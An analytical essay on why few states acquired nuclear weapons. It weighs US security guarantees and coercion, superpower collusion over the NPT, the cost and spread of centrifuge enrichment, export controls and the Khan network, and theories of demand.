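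President Carter then put the settlement at risk by planning to withdraw all American ground troops by 1982. The US ambassador was surprised that South Korean officials wanted a public promise of nuclear protection like the one Japan had. They had treated the American nuclear weapons in their country as their guarantee of protection, and now expected to lose at least some of them.

Carter wanted Park to know that a move towards nuclear weapons would end the security relationship. The threat was weak because Carter was already planning to withdraw US troops from South Korea. He later dropped that plan, but South Korean scientists still carried out the secret 1982 plutonium experiment described earlier.

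South Korea is evidence that both alliances and superpower pressure mattered, since Park's government started the programme as American protection weakened, and gave it up under pressure from Washington. Ford combined protection with pressure, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to ending the programme. South Korea was also an easy case for Washington because the programme was young and depended on foreign suppliers. Debs and Monteiro would expect a country that weak to give way.

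### Taiwan

Taiwan started a nuclear weapons programme in 1967, three years after China's first test, even though it had a defence treaty with the United States. It bought a Canadian research reactor of the type India used to make plutonium for its 1974 test, and worked on a small reprocessing laboratory. In 1976, Taiwan promised to stop reprocessing after pressure from the United States, which could threaten the supply of fuel for the island's nuclear power stations.

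The United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later. Taiwanese scientists resumed secret nuclear work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been passing information to the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan close the research reactor.

Taiwan no longer had a formal guarantee by the time of this second retreat, so a guarantee cannot explain it. Taiwan still depended on the United States for arms and reactor fuel, which supports Lanoszka's view that dependence gives a protector its best leverage. But the United States needed a spy to know when to use that leverage, and Lanoszka also emphasises how often Taiwan evaded American pressure.

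Ladha (2017), in *In the Shadow of the Umbrella*, considers guarantees generally effective but treats Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as important exceptions. All three moved some way towards nuclear weapons while under American protection.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that other countries learned from what happened to South Korea and Taiwan. Once the United States had shown that it would punish its own allies, governments that depended on it had a reason not to start a nuclear weapons programme. Lanoszka doubts that many countries learned this lesson, because American officials acted quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan.

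### Allies with the bomb, and a neutral without it

Britain and France are the clearest cases of American allies that built nuclear weapons. Britain decided to build them in 1947, after the US Congress had restricted nuclear cooperation and before NATO existed. France tested its first bomb in 1960, eleven years after joining the alliance. Both feared that the United States might not come to their defence, so neither case supports the idea that a guarantee is enough to stop an ally wanting a bomb.

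The British and French cases are less useful for judging American coercion, because Washington never pressed either country as hard as it later pressed South Korea. Washington began sharing nuclear weapons technology with Britain in 1958 and agreed in 1962 to supply it with Polaris missiles. No country with an American defence treaty has built its first nuclear weapon since France did, which fits the view that American pressure became more effective once Washington took non-proliferation more seriously.

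Sweden was outside the US alliance and had no formal security guarantee, but it still gave up its weapons programme. In 1963, Prime Minister Tage Erlander told the United States that Sweden could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but didn't want to, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany obtained them (Verdier 2008, *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*). The United States could therefore help satisfy Sweden by restraining its ally West Germany.

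Verdier contrasts Sweden with Norway, which he says ruled out nuclear weapons as soon as it joined NATO. He dates its entry to 1954, but Norway was a founding member in 1949. Lanoszka attributes Norway's restraint mainly to domestic politics, so Norway is doubtful evidence for the effect of a security guarantee.

### Why the superpowers needed each other

In the 1950s, both superpowers saw advantages in letting some allies have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union helped China's weapons programme before withdrawing its support, and the United States planned to share weapons with NATO allies. By the mid-1960s, China had become Moscow's rival and France was pulling out of NATO's military command. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that these experiences made both governments reconsider, because a nuclear-armed ally had proved hard to control.

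Neither superpower wanted to restrain its friends while the other armed its own, so each needed the other's cooperation. Coe and Vaynman call this cooperation collusion because the two governments reached their understanding privately and at the expense of certain states.

Pressing a determined government takes so much effort that even two superpowers could not do it everywhere. They could rely on pressure only if most states complied willingly, as part of a bargain that left them better off than they would be in a world full of nuclear powers. Those states would stay willing only if they knew the superpowers would press the few that refused, since otherwise their rivals would be free to build bombs.

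A hypothetical example shows how these conditions depend on each other. Suppose 100 states could build a bomb, and the superpowers can press at most ten of them. Eight want nuclear weapons whatever happens, while the other 92 will hold back as long as nobody else builds them. If the superpowers press the eight, the arrangement holds. If they do nothing, the eight build bombs, and suppose this leads 20 of their neighbours to start programmes too. The superpowers would then face 28 determined states, nearly three times as many as they could press.

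Coe and Vaynman test their theory against diplomatic history and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or comply with it. In the diplomatic history, they find American and Soviet officials cooperating on the treaty's text, urging reluctant states to accept it and responding to suspicious nuclear activity. They report that the data support their predictions.

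This is evidence about how the superpowers behaved. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that the non-proliferation regime greatly reduced the number of nuclear states, but this conclusion follows from their theory and is harder to check. It is true only if many of the willing states would have changed course had the superpowers not pressured others. Erlander's remark about West Germany suggests that at least one might have.

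### What it cost to win a signature

Verdier explains why the superpowers pressed or rewarded some states much more than others. Offering every country the same terms would have meant satisfying the most reluctant one and giving all the others more than necessary. Negotiating a separate deal with each country would have avoided that excess but taken far more work.

He therefore expects states to fall into three groups. Those that give up little by renouncing nuclear weapons, such as Mexico or Senegal, should join on the treaty's terms alone. Countries such as South Korea and Taiwan also need a security guarantee, a private deal or a threat. A few, including India, Israel and Pakistan, would demand too much in return for signing, so the superpowers leave them out of the treaty and may punish them for not joining.

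Verdier's mathematical model starts with two rival states, each tempted to arm against the other. Let *z* be the intensity of their rivalry, *c* the cost of building nuclear weapons, *a* the reward for joining the treaty and *d* the penalty for staying out. A state will join and comply, rather than refuse, only if:

**a + d ≥ z − c**

If a bomb is worth 10 units to a state in its rivalry and costs 4 to build, the reward for forgoing it and the penalty for building it must total at least 6 to dissuade the state. If the bomb were more expensive, less pressure would be needed.

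A state might also join and cheat. If *s* is the penalty for cheating and *p* the chance of detection, and a cheat who is caught also loses the reward, the same assumptions imply that honesty pays only if:

**p × (a + s) ≥ z − c**

The reward and the penalty would together have to be worth 12 units if the chance of detection were 50 per cent, and 24 if it were 25 per cent. Guarantees and threats therefore work better if inspectors or intelligence services are likely to notice cheating, as the Taiwanese case also suggests.

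Verdier reports that a state's decision to join was statistically related to how burdensome compliance would be and to the rewards and threats it received. But he models the nuclear powers as a single player whose threats everyone believes. Coe and Vaynman try to explain how the superpowers came to act together. The German and Korean cases show how uncertain the threats could be.

### American strategy or Cold War circumstances?

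The historian Francis Gavin goes further and treats non-proliferation as a central aim of American strategy since 1945, alongside containing the Soviet Union and promoting open markets. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), he argues that the United States used the NPT, along with other treaties, coercion and security guarantees, to keep nuclear weapons from friends and enemies alike.

One weakness of Gavin's argument is that almost any policy can be made to fit it, as Julia Macdonald points out in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), which reviews his article together with Coe and Vaynman's. The policies Gavin lists include arming allies, sharing nuclear weapons with them and helping their civilian nuclear industries, and Macdonald wonders what the list leaves out.

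Gibbons also gives the United States the central role in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, but emphasises persuasion. She argues that states closely tied to the American-led order were fairly easy to persuade to join non-proliferation agreements, while those with weaker ties needed personal appeals from American leaders or material rewards. Washington used coercion mainly against hostile states, and it often failed.

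In Craig, Amadae and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 15-35* (2024), Miller replies that many of Gibbons's examples look like coercion. The United States and Canada implied that Japan could lose nuclear supplies if it did not ratify the NPT. A personal appeal from an American president may also contain an unspoken threat to the relationship. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters for judging how long American influence can last, because persuasion based on shared interests could survive a decline in American power better than pressure could.

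The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in the same forum as Macdonald, objects that Gavin gives non-proliferation too much independent importance, as do Coe and Vaynman. He argues that the superpowers' priorities changed in the 1960s because the Soviet Union became able to strike the United States with nuclear weapons. Once each side could destroy the other, both wanted to stabilise Europe, where a war between them was most likely to begin. Sharing nuclear weapons with allies had become too dangerous, and a nuclear-armed West Germany was Moscow's greatest fear. On his account, cooperation on the NPT was partly a result of this wider settlement in Europe.

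A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany), according to research by Balazs Szalontai that Nuti cites. The diplomat thought that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. West Germany had already signed the treaty, and a nuclear-armed India might be useful against China.

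The United States made similar exceptions. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, it wanted Pakistan's help and set aside its objections to the country's nuclear programme. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said Washington would set them aside "for the time being".

These exceptions count against any claim that the superpowers consistently enforced non-proliferation. They fit Nuti's account better, because he expects pressure to vary with Cold War priorities. But he agrees that the superpowers colluded once they had settled the treaty's main terms, so he disagrees with Coe and Vaynman mostly about why the cooperation began. Fear of West Germany probably better explains why the Soviet Union cooperated, but it doesn't explain why Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan so hard in the mid-1970s, after West Germany had signed the treaty.

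### Allied doubts in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's return to office in January 2025 revived doubts about American guarantees, because he had repeatedly questioned whether the United States should defend allies that spend too little on their own forces. In March 2025 his administration briefly stopped sending Ukraine military aid and intelligence. Analysts now discuss "friendly" proliferation, the subject of Dalton (2026), *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*.

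In South Korea, public support for a national bomb was high before Trump returned to office, and in 2025 the Asan Institute, a research organisation in Seoul, found about 76 per cent in favour. Support was lower in a 2024 CSIS survey of South Korean officials, scholars and business leaders, where 34 per cent supported acquiring nuclear weapons and 53 per cent opposed it.

The difference suggests that fear of the consequences matters. Support for a bomb in South Korean polls also tends to fall when the question mentions sanctions or damage to the American alliance, which favours the coercion argument.

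South Korea's official policy has stayed within the NPT. President Yoon Suk-yeol suggested in January 2023 that the country might build nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. That April, the United States set up a new group to consult with Seoul on nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the treaty. The exchange resembled the one that gave West Germany its seat in NATO's nuclear planning group, and it supports the view that better security guarantees reduce demand for nuclear weapons.

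Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, has also rejected nuclear armament. In November 2025 the United States agreed to support steps towards civilian uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, and approved nuclear-powered submarines for the country. Fifty years earlier, Washington had stopped South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant. South Korea is now a rich industrial power and much harder to coerce, so Debs and Monteiro would expect Washington to rely more on offers. However, these offers could also shorten the time South Korea would need to build a bomb.

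If Lanoszka is right, American troop levels in South Korea are again the main thing to watch. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 said that South Korea could take the main responsibility for deterring North Korea, with more limited American support. A month earlier, Congress had restricted spending on cutting the force below 28,500 troops. A large withdrawal followed by secret South Korean work on nuclear weapons would repeat the pattern of the 1970s. If the troops left and South Korea did no such work, Lanoszka's theory would look weaker.

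European governments have mostly looked for another protector. Friedrich Merz, soon to become German chancellor, called in February 2025 for talks with Britain and France about nuclear protection. President Macron then offered to discuss how French nuclear weapons might help protect Europe, and in July Britain and France agreed that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. In March 2026 Macron announced a larger French arsenal and closer involvement of European allies, but France alone would still decide whether to use the weapons.

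Germany still officially says it will not build its own bomb. Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk was more ambiguous in March 2025, when he told parliament that Poland should pursue opportunities related to nuclear weapons. He also welcomed the French offer.

Europe's search for French and British protection supports the guarantee theory more than the idea that states generally want their own arsenals. If France could not provide a convincing substitute for the American guarantee and Germany or Poland began a weapons programme, that would be stronger evidence that the guarantee had been restraining them. If Washington still wanted to stop them, it would also test Debs and Monteiro's claim that threats do not stop strong allies.

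In Coe and Vaynman's theory, Russia's conduct matters too. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and signed a defence treaty with Pyongyang. If South Korea responded by building its own bomb, the cause could be the end of great-power cooperation as much as a loss of faith in the United States.

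## Did the cost and difficulty of enrichment keep states out?

Alliances and superpower pressure help explain why some governments gave up a weapon they might have built. Many others may never have been able to build one, because making fissile material was beyond their means. The Pentagon's 1963 list of reasons for restraint included cost, which was a strong reason at the time. Enrichment has since become much cheaper, and scholars disagree about whether its cost still prevents any state from building a weapon.

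### Why the material is the hard part

Wood, Glaser and Kemp call producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon (*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, 2008). American spending on the Manhattan Project during the Second World War supports their view. The project cost about $2 billion, of which more than 80 per cent went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that enriched uranium and produced plutonium. About 4 per cent went on the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs.

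Weapon design later became easier as physicists published more and computers improved. In the mid-1960s the US weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists to design a bomb without using secret information, and its experts judged the result credible. Making a warhead small enough for a missile is still difficult, but a government needs fissile material before it can build a warhead of any size.

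### From 44 acres to a gymnasium

The first large enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge covered 44 acres under one roof, employed 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Yet it could make only enough uranium for about 20 weapons a year. All five recognised nuclear powers built large diffusion plants. Argentina, the only other country to build a diffusion plant, built a small one.

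By the 1960s, engineers had made the gas centrifuge practical, which removed most of these demands. In a 2025 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp said that a centrifuge plant with the capacity of the Oak Ridge building would fit in a high-school gymnasium and use about as much electricity as an office building of that size. A plant for one bomb a year would be smaller. In a passage in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build such a plant for as little as $20 million in 2014 prices.

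Commercial companies switched to centrifuges too, because they use much less power than diffusion. By 2008, according to Wood and colleagues, only two diffusion plants were still running, in the United States and France. The American plant, in Paducah, Kentucky, closed in 2013.

The new plants are also quicker to misuse. Kemp says a diffusion plant needed about a year to switch from making reactor fuel to making weapons-grade uranium, while a centrifuge plant needs about a day. He thinks a large commercial plant could produce its first bomb's worth within about a day and a half. Even if inspectors saw everything and reported it at once, other governments would have no time to respond. The IAEA's goal of detecting the loss of highly enriched uranium within one month offers little protection against such rapid production.

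### What a reactor needs, and what it costs

Utilities buy enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which measure the effort of dividing uranium into an enriched part and a depleted part. The US Energy Information Administration gives the standard formula in EIA's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026):

**SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) / x)**

*P*, *W* and *F* are the masses of enriched product, waste and natural uranium feed, and *p*, *w* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in each. To make one kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, a plant might take in 9.2 kilograms of natural uranium and discard 8.2 kilograms of waste at 0.25 per cent. This requires about 6.9 SWU. A 1-gigawatt reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of this fuel a year, which requires about 137,000 SWU to produce.

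The figure is similar for the United States, where the owners of 94 reactors bought 13 million SWU in 2025, or about 138,000 per reactor. Fuel needs vary with the reactor and the price of natural uranium, so 100,000 SWU a year is a round number for one reactor.

The spot price for a single prompt delivery was $200 per SWU in June 2026, according to a quarterly report by the American enrichment company Centrus (2026). At that price the reactor's enrichment would cost $20 million a year. Most utilities pay less because they signed long-term contracts earlier. US reactor owners paid an average of $108.70 per SWU in 2025, according to EIA. At that price the enrichment would cost about $11 million a year.

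A national plant costs far more. Acton estimates in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that developing enrichment technology on a meaningful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars. At 5 per cent, the interest on $300 million is $15 million a year, before the cost of building and staffing a plant. In July 2026 Centrus signed a $900 million contract with the US government to expand its plant in Ohio, part of what it calls a "multi-billion-dollar" expansion. Interest on $900 million at the same rate would be $45 million a year, more than twice the reactor's bill at the spot price. The contract is only a rough guide, because it is for a more highly enriched reactor fuel.

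Pakistan's planned civilian plant looks much cheaper, with a budget of about $128 million according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Pakistan's Growing Uranium Enrichment Program*. But Pakistan had already developed its centrifuges for weapons, so the plant's budget did not have to cover that work.

Making a bomb takes far less enrichment than fueling a reactor for a year. By Kemp's figures, a full-size commercial plant can supply about 40 reactors or make uranium for 800 bombs a year. The enrichment needed to fuel one reactor for a year could therefore produce uranium for about 20 bombs, at roughly 5,000 separative work units (SWU) per bomb.

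| Purpose | SWU a year | Value at $200 per SWU |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size commercial plant | 4 million | $800 million |
| One 1-gigawatt reactor | 100,000 | $20 million |
| Uranium for one weapon | 5,000 | $1 million |

An enrichment plant able to make material for one bomb a year would meet only 5 per cent of a single reactor's fuel needs, and its annual output would sell for about $1 million. Even if the plant cost only $20 million, those sales would barely cover the interest. No government would build such a plant for the fuel, so outsiders see uneconomic enrichment as a sign that a state wants a bomb, or at least the option to build one.

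A plant's small size isn't reliable evidence by itself that a country wants weapons. A company developing a new centrifuge has to start with a small plant, and Brazil wants enriched uranium for a naval reactor. Kemp also lists Japan among the countries with small programmes. He gives it enough capacity for perhaps 15 bombs a year, compared with one for Iran, although he says he had not updated the Japanese figure recently. Japan had planned something larger, but most of its centrifuges broke down. Other governments object much less to Japan's plant because they trust Japan.

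### A market that made national plants unnecessary

For most countries with reactors, buying fuel abroad has been the obvious choice. Acton counted 71 states and Taiwan with significant nuclear activities but only 14 states operating enrichment plants. He adds that enrichment typically accounts for no more than 5 per cent of the cost of electricity. Consumers would therefore hardly notice if a national plant halved the cost of enrichment.

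The United States has more reactors than any other country. Its reactor owners bought enrichment from four sellers in 2025, and only 23 per cent of it was of American origin. Russia supplied 26 per cent, France 18 and Britain 14. A plant can be profitable without a large home market if it exports. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, exports from its plants in the Netherlands, which has one power reactor, and Germany, which has none. But a newcomer would have to compete with companies that have run centrifuges for decades.

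The fuel market also helps prevent proliferation because a government that can easily buy fuel has more trouble explaining why it needs an enrichment plant. Without the market, dozens of governments would have had a respectable reason to build one, and inspectors would have had to watch them all.

Buyers take a risk by depending on a few foreign suppliers. Under the Shah, Iran invested in a French-led enrichment company, but after the 1979 revolution it never received the enriched uranium it expected. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich at home. The IAEA now keeps a reserve of reactor-grade uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their supply for political reasons.

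Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made the risk more serious. Centrus reports that the world market is oversupplied with Russian enrichment and would be undersupplied without it. The spot price has risen sixfold since August 2018, when it was $34 and a reactor's annual enrichment would have cost $3.4 million. This has improved the case for new plants, but mainly for companies with many customers. A country with one or two reactors would still spend less by signing a long contract or stockpiling several years' fuel than by building its own plant.

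Kemp suggests a test for governments that say they enrich for energy security. A reactor needs finished fuel assemblies as well as enriched uranium, so a government worried about foreign suppliers should also want to make the assemblies itself. He says neither Iran nor Japan has seriously pursued this. The claim fits Iran, whose power reactor at Bushehr runs on Russian fuel, but it is unfair to Japan, which has several fuel factories.

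### How exporters tried to keep control

The NPT already prohibited its members from exporting nuclear equipment without safeguards. India showed the weakness of relying on that rule in 1974, when it exploded a device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, the main exporters began meeting in London, including France, which had not joined the treaty.

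In 1978 these governments published common guidelines that required buyers of listed nuclear items to accept safeguards on them and promise not to use them for explosives. They also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but they did not meet again until 1991, when Iraq's secret programme showed how much a determined buyer could obtain. In 1992 they added a second list, of industrial goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. They also agreed that states other than the recognised nuclear powers could buy nuclear items only if they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material.

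The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members and decides by consensus, but its guidelines are not legally binding. Each government has to write them into its own export law, which can take years. *Implementation of Understandings Reached at the 2005, 2012, and 2013 Nuclear Suppliers* (2014), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, put into effect decisions made as early as 2005. Members also make exceptions. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards, although India's nuclear test had prompted them to start meeting.

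Suppliers control the most sensitive technology more strictly. According to Acton, Urenco's three governments and Russia normally refuse to sell enrichment technology. Urenco's governments have made exceptions for the United States and France, and Russia has made one for China. Urenco supplies its centrifuges as a "black box", so the buyer can run the plant without learning the machines' secret details.

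The United States has also tried to persuade buyers of its reactors to renounce enrichment. The United Arab Emirates agreed, but Kemp says it can drop the promise if another country in the region gets better terms. Saudi Arabia refused. In autumn 2025 Kemp said that, based on leaks, the agreement the Trump administration was negotiating with the Saudis appeared to contain no such promise.

Controls on ordinary industrial goods are harder to enforce. Acton cites an estimate that about 110 states can make at least some of the dual-use components used in nuclear facilities. More than half of those states are outside the suppliers' group.

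### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco in the early 1970s. He took centrifuge designs home and led Pakistan's enrichment programme. Exporting countries' control lists then focused on complete nuclear equipment, so his buyers could order many parts and materials separately from European companies that did not know, or did not ask, what they were for.

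Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His associates worked through trading companies in Dubai and had parts for Libya made in Malaysia, which did not belong to the suppliers' group. An export official who saw only one order had little reason to suspect a weapons programme. After Khan confessed in 2004, the UN Security Council required every country to have export controls, whether or not it made nuclear equipment.

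The political scientist Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, calls the spread of centrifuges a non-proliferation success, which is nearly the opposite of the usual lesson that one well-placed thief can defeat the whole system. Khan's plans were incomplete and described a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. Buyers did not get the designers' unwritten knowledge of why they had chosen certain materials and dimensions. Khan complained that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure and trained people.

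Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries that developed simpler machines on their own took an average of two. Khan's customers also all used the same parts, so intelligence services that recognised those parts in one country could look for them elsewhere. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya.

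The comparison with simpler programmes shows that the stolen design was a poor choice, but it doesn't show that the network slowed its customers down. Libya might have made no centrifuges without Khan. North Korea chose a better Pakistani model and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery points out that North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the network did not speed up its first bomb. He accepts that enrichment has probably enlarged the country's arsenal. Pakistan, which first used the stolen design, did build a bomb with enriched uranium.

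### Could almost any state do it?

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could make a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. He draws on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and on declassified American and British government studies. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources".

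Kemp's favourite example is Australia, whose programme never employed more than six people, none with experience in enrichment or similar machinery. They still developed a working centrifuge in about six years, the slowest time on his list, where the average was about two. A programme can stay hidden for much longer than it takes to develop a centrifuge. Kemp says American intelligence took about 21 years to discover China's centrifuges and 34 to recognise the Soviet Union's.

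Kemp argues that controls on technology cannot explain why so few countries built bombs, because so many could enrich uranium. Italy and Sweden both worked on centrifuges but did not go on to build bombs. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that most capable states seem satisfied with having the option of a weapon, and he recommends addressing the threats and desire for status that make governments want one.

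Kemp's evidence is strongest for industrial countries. His sample is of countries that tried to build centrifuges, so it leaves out governments that looked at the likely cost and never began. His development times also end once a design is ready for a plant, so they exclude the time needed to build the plant and run it long enough to produce the enriched uranium. Kemp says that Japan and Brazil have struggled to make centrifuges that last, although a weapons programme could tolerate more breakdowns than a commercial plant could.

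Acton's estimate of a few hundred million dollars is higher than Kemp's $20 million for a plant partly because Acton includes the cost of developing the technology and assumes a larger effort. But even Acton's figure is small for a government that can afford a power reactor, which Kemp prices at $10 billion. The cost of enrichment is therefore a poor explanation for restraint in the thirty or so countries with nuclear power.

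Being caught could cost a state far more than the enrichment plant itself. Kemp estimates that sanctions since 1995 have cost Iran about $360 billion in 2025 dollars, mostly in lost exports and foreign investment.

Timing also limits Kemp's conclusion. By his own account, technology was a real barrier that gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Many governments decided whether to join the NPT before then, when they still associated enrichment with plants like Oak Ridge. High costs could have kept some of them from seeking nuclear weapons long enough for treaty membership to become normal. Cost probably explains much of the restraint in the 1960s, but much less of the restraint since the 1980s.

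According to Nextgov, Kemp accepts that export controls still slow the spread of more advanced centrifuges and hinder other routes to a bomb. But MIT News reported on his evidence, from public sources, that North Korea may have got round supply restrictions by learning to make centrifuge equipment itself.

### Badly run programmes

Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) explains why weapons projects could fail even if basic enrichment is easy. Hymans finds that at least half of the projects begun after 1970 definitely failed. Even the successful ones generally took much longer than expected, although the technology was older and better known than in the 1940s.

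Hymans argues that poor management delayed nuclear weapons programmes in many developing countries. A programme needs scientists who can admit mistakes, argue with their superiors and stick with a problem for years. Rulers without strong institutions interfered with the work, rewarded loyalty over competence and demanded quick results, which made their scientists less professional.

Iraq and Libya fit his account, and Kemp names Libya and possibly Iraq as the cases where poor institutions were the main obstacle. Montgomery cites research showing that personal dictatorships seek nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often, and if that pattern holds, the leaders who most alarm other countries are often the least able to build a bomb.

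Pakistan and North Korea do not fit this explanation well. Montgomery describes harmful rivalry between Pakistan's uranium and plutonium teams and almost no supervision of Khan, and North Korea is one of the world's most personal dictatorships. Bad management may have delayed both countries, but both still built nuclear weapons. Export controls also became stricter after 1970, and some programmes faced inspections and air strikes, so Hymans cannot attribute every delay to management. Nor can management explain why other governments never started a programme.

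Export controls and bad management can reinforce each other. A capable team that can't buy a component will usually learn to make it, but a badly run programme depends more on imports, so a blocked shipment can delay it for years. Kemp accepts this for Libya and Iraq. Export controls may therefore matter mainly in a few countries, an effect that is easy to miss in a comparison of twenty.

### Does foreign help matter?

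Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) focuses on the most dangerous kind of nuclear assistance, including help with enrichment, reprocessing and weapon design. He identifies at least fourteen such transfers between 1958 and 2002, and finds that countries that received them were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann examined civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received more of this help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced a security threat. Training and reactors make a later bomb cheaper to build, which may tempt a government that feels threatened.

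Montgomery replies that help often fails because the countries that most need it are least able to use it. A government without good engineers buys a complicated machine, cannot repair it, and may abandon a simpler design it could have mastered. Pakistan did something like this when it dropped its own design for Khan's.

The type of help may explain part of the disagreement. France helped Israel build the Dimona reactor and its plutonium plant from the late 1950s, and the Israelis could learn directly from French engineers working on the site. Khan mostly sold drawings and parts. But there are only fourteen transfers to compare, too few for a statistical study to show much about which kind of help mattered.

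The selection problem described earlier for IAEA assistance also affects Kroenig's and Fuhrmann's studies, since governments that already want a bomb are more likely to seek help. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller finds that countries with nuclear power have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argues that a power programme makes a weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

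Kemp offered his students a much higher estimate. He counted 25 countries that have had weapons programmes, broadly defined, and judged that 80 per cent of them used civilian technology or expertise. He then compared those 20 countries with the 32 that have nuclear power:

**(25 × 0.8) ÷ 32 = 62.5 per cent**

Kemp treated this as roughly the chance that a country with civilian nuclear power will eventually try to use it for weapons. The figure is almost certainly too high for that, because a country can use civilian technology without having nuclear power. Libya and North Korea both sought weapons, but neither has ever had a working power reactor. Kemp also included governments that wanted only the option of a bomb. The calculation is evidence that civilian and military programmes have often overlapped, but not that one caused the other.

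### Would newer technology change this?

Montgomery is equally sceptical that 3D printing, artificial intelligence or better satellites will transform proliferation. A new technology has to reach a country, work there and fit into its weapons programme, which gives other governments time to react. They have often responded to new routes to the bomb by tightening controls, as they did after discovering the programmes in Iraq and Libya.

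3D printing might help a government make centrifuge parts, but it would still need skilled operators and special metal powders, some of which already fall under export controls. Montgomery adds that printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as ordinary ones, and that such heat probably helped analysts find a secret North Korean plant at Kangson. Kemp, however, says that centrifuge plants have no suspicious heat signature and are almost impossible to find by technical means.

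Montgomery expects artificial intelligence to help both states seeking enrichment and analysts trying to detect them. It might speed up the design of centrifuge components and help analysts identify likely factories. He cites a 2021 trial in which researchers used machine learning to search news articles for signs of proliferation and missed known cases, but that trial is too old to be strong evidence about current systems. His argument about the unwritten knowledge that Khan's customers lacked is more lasting, though it would be weaker if AI systems could supply some of that knowledge.

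## Did most states simply not want the bomb?

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) cites an estimate that by the mid-1990s about thirty countries had the industry and scientists to build nuclear weapons in a crash programme. Most of them have never tried. *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2023) points out that Americans have traditionally assumed states value the bomb so highly that only controls on supply can stop its spread. If few governments wanted it in the first place, the treaty and its inspectors may deserve less credit.

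Low demand is easy to misuse as an explanation, because a government's failure to build a bomb can look like proof that it didn't want one. A theory of demand is useful only if some evidence could count against it. Sagan complains that scholars too often start from a nuclear decision and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it.

### Motives for wanting a bomb

Sagan distinguishes three motives for building a bomb: security, domestic politics and prestige. According to the security theory, a state builds a bomb when it faces a serious threat, usually a nuclear-armed rival, and cannot rely on a protector. Sagan challenges this theory by comparing European states in the 1950s. He argues that West Germany, Italy, Sweden and several others had as much reason as France to fear the Soviet Union and doubt American protection, yet only France built a bomb. He attributes this to French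 leaders' wish to remain a great power after losing an empire. The comparison weakens the security theory less than he suggests, because West Germany depended far more on American troops than France did.

India is his main example of domestic politics. China tested a bomb in 1964, and American intelligence thought India could follow by about 1968, but India waited until 1974. Its officials argued over the bomb in those years. Homi Bhabha, the head of the atomic energy commission, claimed that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, which left out the reactors and the plutonium plants. His successor opposed nuclear explosives and stopped the preparations. When Indira Gandhi finally approved a test, she consulted a few advisers and scientists, and her defence minister reportedly heard of the final decision ten days before the test. India was in recession, and her popularity rose by a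 third in the month after the test.

The domestic theory would be weakened if programmes usually started and stopped as foreign threats came and went, while the same people stayed in charge. The Indian evidence is circumstantial, because Gandhi never explained her decision and a rise in the polls doesn't prove that she sought one. *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation* argues that security concerns shape both domestic politics and norms. That may be true, but it makes the security theory almost impossible to refute unless its supporters say in advance which threats they expect to lead to a bomb.

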